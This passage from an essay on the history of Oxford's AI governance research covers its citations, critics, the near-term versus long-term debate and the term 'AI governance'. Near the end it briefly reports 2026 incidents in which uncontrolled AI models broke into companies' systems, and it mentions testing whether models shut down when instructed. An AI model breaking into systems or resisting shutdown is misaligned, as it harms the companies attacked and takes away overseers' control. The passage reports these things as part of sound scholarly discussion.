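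Citation counts are easier to find for FHI's older work on existential risk than for GovAI's papers. Cremer and Kemp (2021) found in *Democratising Risk* that two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 Google Scholar citations between them by 10 May 2021, while a 2018 paper with a different framework had 24. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but Bostrom's still averaged about 39 a year each, compared with about eight for the newer one. His definition of existential risk was clearly the standard one, but these figures don't measure how the governance research was received.

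GovAI's blog posts had a large audience among effective altruists and AI researchers. Dafoe's essay on the purpose of AI governance research got more votes than any other post on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020. The guide to writing NeurIPS impact statements had over 14,000 views, while the conference received about 12,000 abstracts.

### What political scientists took from it

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, most of them political scientists at Stockholm University, set out their own research agenda in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They were interested in regulation beyond the nation-state, which had grown quickly. The Council of Europe counted 166 AI governance initiatives started by international organizations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 started by national authorities.

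The agenda was presented as a complement to earlier ones, including Dafoe's, and cited the Oxford research for specific points. It cited Dafoe's agenda on the danger that competitors will neglect safety, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp for the description of AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no clear center. It also cited a 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. The lesson was that regulation would work only if states overcame their mistrust and their fear of being exploited by others.

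The citations were sometimes selective. Tallberg and colleagues cited Ding for China's plans to use AI in its armed forces, although Ding had found that economic growth was China's main immediate motive. When they discussed sharing AI companies' profits more widely, they cited other writers and did not mention the Windfall Clause.

They complained mainly that existing research described institutions or gave policy advice, but seldom explained why governments had created those institutions rather than others. They suggested looking at power, interests and ideas, which offer different explanations for the EU's AI Act. The EU may have acted because its large market lets it set rules that foreign companies follow, because states and companies gain from common rules, or because campaigners persuaded officials to treat AI as a question of fundamental rights. Each explanation implies something different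 about what the EU will do next. If market power is the main reason, for example, the EU would probably regulate less confidently when companies can afford to leave.

This criticism applies to Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who wanted to know which design would work best, but less so to Leung, who looked in her thesis for a general pattern in how states gain control of new technologies.

Tallberg and colleagues also classed Dafoe's approach as "outcome-based", meaning that he started from a good or bad outcome AI might cause and looked for institutions that would make it more or less likely. A procedure-based approach gives more weight to how people make the rules and who takes part. If a company gave away $250 billion under the Windfall Clause, the outcome could be excellent, but the company's directors would have set the terms of a promise to the whole world, and people everywhere would have had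 a say only in how the money was spent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn did not list public participation as a separate requirement in their paper on superintelligence either.

The Swedish article is only one review, but its authors knew the Oxford research well. They drew facts and arguments from it without adopting Dafoe's list of questions as a research program for their own discipline.

### Present harms and distant risks

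The dispute with AI ethics predates GovAI's agenda. In 2016 Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, described worries about superintelligence as a distraction from the real problems of existing AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng doubted that anyone could usefully work on the problem so early. Crawford's objection, now known as the distraction argument, was that distant risks draw limited money and attention away from present harms, leaving less help for the people who suffer those harms, often members of marginalized groups. GovAI was an obvious target because Dafoe's agenda contained so little on discrimination.

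The second step is a factual claim, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show how legislators divide their time, which was the concern of those who criticized the donor-backed fellows in Washington.

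It is also unclear whether research on extreme risks took money from AI ethics. Open Philanthropy gave to causes as different as animal welfare and biosecurity, so without GovAI it might well have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. The argument that extreme-risk research diverted resources is stronger for money and time already set aside for AI, such as a university's budget for AI policy posts or the time of a parliamentary inquiry.

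For years, critics made the distraction argument mostly in the press. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs and assesses it and two other objections as philosophical arguments.

Some replies to skeptics came from Oxford. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not close enough to be a threat. Dafoe and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. A danger that may be decades away can still deserve attention now if precautions would also take decades. Etzioni could have replied that early precautions are likely to be the wrong ones, which was closer to Ng's point.

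### Four dimensions instead of two labels

Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge thought that exchanges like this went wrong partly because of the labels "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they pointed out that writers used the labels inconsistently. Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already dealing with, but long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI was.

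They proposed describing research along four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table applies these dimensions to the question of whether facial recognition will make authoritarian governments harder to remove.

| Dimension | Choice for the researcher | Facial recognition and authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI or much more advanced AI | Current AI, since police forces already use it |
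| Impacts | Immediate effects or effects far in the future | Both: arrests now, and perhaps decades of repression |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems or speculative ones | Arrests are well documented, but the effect on a government's survival is uncertain |
| Extremity | Problems of any size or only very large ones | From one wrongful arrest to a country that can no longer change its rulers |

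Neither of the old labels fits this question, because a researcher who studies wrongful arrests and one who fears permanent dictatorship need many of the same facts, such as how accurate the software is and who can stop the police from using it. They could collect those facts together, even if one then helped the people arrested and the other studied how regimes fall.

Prunkl and Whittlestone classified AI Now's work as focused on the immediate effects of current systems, and GovAI's as focused on the long-term effects of systems at every level of ability. They thought researchers had neglected the area between these, the medium- and long-term effects of existing or near-future AI. They praised Dafoe for stating openly that he focused on extreme risks, but thought he could have explained his reasons further.

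Their scheme helps people find out what they disagree about, but it cannot settle a disagreement over values. Someone who believes the worst-off should come first will probably study discrimination, however large or certain the other problems are.

The proposal was received favorably in AI ethics. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarized it and called the divide artificial. But AI safety and AI ethics researchers continued to work mostly separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify papers on safety or ethics, then examined co-authorship. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the groups were equally large and people chose co-authors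 at random. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the groups.

The same data show more overlap than the headline figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller covered only computer science conferences, so their results are weak evidence about the lawyers and political scientists who work on governance.

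### Cremer and Kemp on democracy

The most detailed criticism of FHI's ideas came from people close to the institute. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI, and Luke Kemp had co-written the papers on centralized AI governance with Cihon and Maas. In December 2021 they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. They meant a combination of three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** it would be valuable for people to develop into beings with far greater abilities.
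- **Total utilitarianism:** the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist.
- **Strong longtermism:** in at least some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold even one of these views, let alone all three. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet these views affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential disaster.

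The beliefs also affect priorities. Jason Matheny, later the founding director of CSET, gave a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 million lives on average. By this reasoning, a project with a tiny, unmeasurable effect on extinction risk takes priority over one certain to save a million people today. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to rely on the answer, and that the numbers make a moral choice look like a scientific result.

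Much of GovAI's agenda does not depend on counting future people. If AI had a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives among the living alone, which most moral views would treat as urgent. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives, and only the value of future people could justify making the risk a top priority. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how likely disaster is, and Cremer and Kemp also doubted the evidence on that. They questioned Ord's reliance on the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Dafoe and Zhang helped to run.

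They also questioned why Ord, having named AI as the largest risk, recommended research on making it safe instead of delaying it or putting it under democratic control. They suspected that this recommendation assumed nobody can stop a technology, and offered the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as a counterexample. The treaty is encouraging, but many companies expect to make a fortune from AI, while few stood to make one from changing the weather.

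Cremer and Kemp's other main example was Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance. His defenders say he was only exploring a hypothetical case. Cremer and Kemp replied that he had published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views, so officials might reasonably take it as advice. In a book version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that the approach suits elites who contribute to the risks.

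Critics wanted a wider range of researchers and more public deliberation about which risks are worth taking. GovAI did ask the public for its views in its 2018 survey, but the survey did not give people a part in the decisions.

After publication, Cremer said that some senior researchers had tried to stop the paper, mainly because they feared offending funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill replied that he would gladly fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. His reply was generous, but critics would still have been asking for money from the movement they were criticizing.

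### Culture and ideology

Two later papers, both published in a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*, examined the community around this research. Hendrix (2024) writes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors thought a small group of industrialists limited what people could say in mainstream computer science.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the community, take a job at an AI company and post research on the community's forums. Each step brings in people who already accept the basic ideas, and their work then makes those ideas look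 better supported.

Dafoe used forecasts from the 2016 survey in his agenda, and Ord, at the same institute, relied on the survey in his book. According to Cremer and Kemp, a report for British policymakers then echoed Ord's recommendations. Someone who read all three might think that several groups had reached similar conclusions independently, although much of the evidence came from 352 replies to one questionnaire.

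Researchers who share journals, conferences and assumptions can still reach sound conclusions, as climate scientists do. It matters more whether outsiders check the group's work and whether its members can disagree. GovAI's record on this is mixed. It sent papers to conferences and journals with outside reviewers, and Garfinkel openly challenged the classic arguments, but many of its best-known works were institute reports. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, identifies one likely loss, which is that the study of existential risk has engaged little with sociology or with critical research on security. Scholars in those fields study who gains power when a government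 declares an emergency, which matters a great deal for a proposal like Bostrom's.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader accusation. They argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of a group of movements they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movements' roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism, a philosophy that looked forward to immortality and life in space. Gebru and Torres also argued that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps AI companies escape responsibility for the harm they cause, and that researchers should instead build systems for well-defined tasks.

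FHI fits part of this history. It began with research on human enhancement, Bostrom's book made superintelligence famous, and Musk helped to pay for the center from which GovAI grew. The rest of the argument is less convincing. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything about the people it covers. People who share these influences disagree about the most important practical question, since some are racing to build advanced AI and others want to stop it. Dafoe saw such a race as a danger. Shared influences can explain why the two sides use the same words, but not whether either is wrong. The stronger criticism is that researchers who meant to warn people about AI may have made it more attractive to investors and governments by describing it as enormously powerful.

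### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject both sides of the old dispute: the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They agree with the Oxford researchers that AI is transformative, that its abilities will keep improving quickly and that it may automate AI research. But they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations adapt.

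Their position has a lot in common with research on the lasting effects of existing and near-future AI, an area that Prunkl and Whittlestone found neglected in 2020. It is also close to the view of AI as a general-purpose technology, one of three views that Dafoe described that year.

Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected defense. A hospital with good backups can reopen after a cyberattack, whether a criminal, a hostile state or a badly tested AI model caused it. People in both camps can support resilience without agreeing about superintelligence, but they will still disagree about disasters from which nobody could recover. If such disasters are a real possibility, governments also have to prevent them, and may have to limit what companies build.

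The AI break-ins of 2026 are hard to assign to either side. Models that their developers had failed to control broke into real companies' systems, which was both a present harm and what the Oxford group had feared.

### The meaning of "AI governance"

Dafoe told the *Journal of International Affairs* that AI governance "explores how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". This definition put the transition first but left room for present problems. In the same interview, he added that existing AI would create major governance challenges even if technical progress stopped.

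Others were using the phrase "AI governance" more broadly before Dafoe's agenda came out. In 2017, Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida published "A Layered Model for AI Governance", whose layers were technical standards, ethical principles, and law and social norms. The model did not depend on a transition to far more advanced AI. It came from research on internet governance, so the phrase had at least one origin independent of FHI.

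By 2019 the broad meaning of "AI governance" was common. Lanteigne's *Research summary* (2020) describes a Shanghai institute's review of that year's AI governance, with 44 short articles by 50 experts. Their subjects included ethical principles, government policy, personal data protection, US-China relations, and the quality of journalism about AI. Many contributors discussed the release of GPT-2, and Dafoe and Anderljung wrote an article on the field's rapid growth. Lanteigne welcomed the mix of countries but criticized the editors for including no Black experts.

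The broad meaning of "AI governance" has prevailed. The UN used it in naming its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where many governments were more interested in building capacity than in extreme risks. Dafoe's definition had also broadened by 2022.

The change made it easier for GovAI's researchers to work with lawyers and officials who had no interest in superintelligence. It also made claims about the field's growth harder to interpret, because a former GovAI fellow working in AI governance in the broad sense could be checking a bank's lending software for bias or testing whether a model will shut down when instructed.
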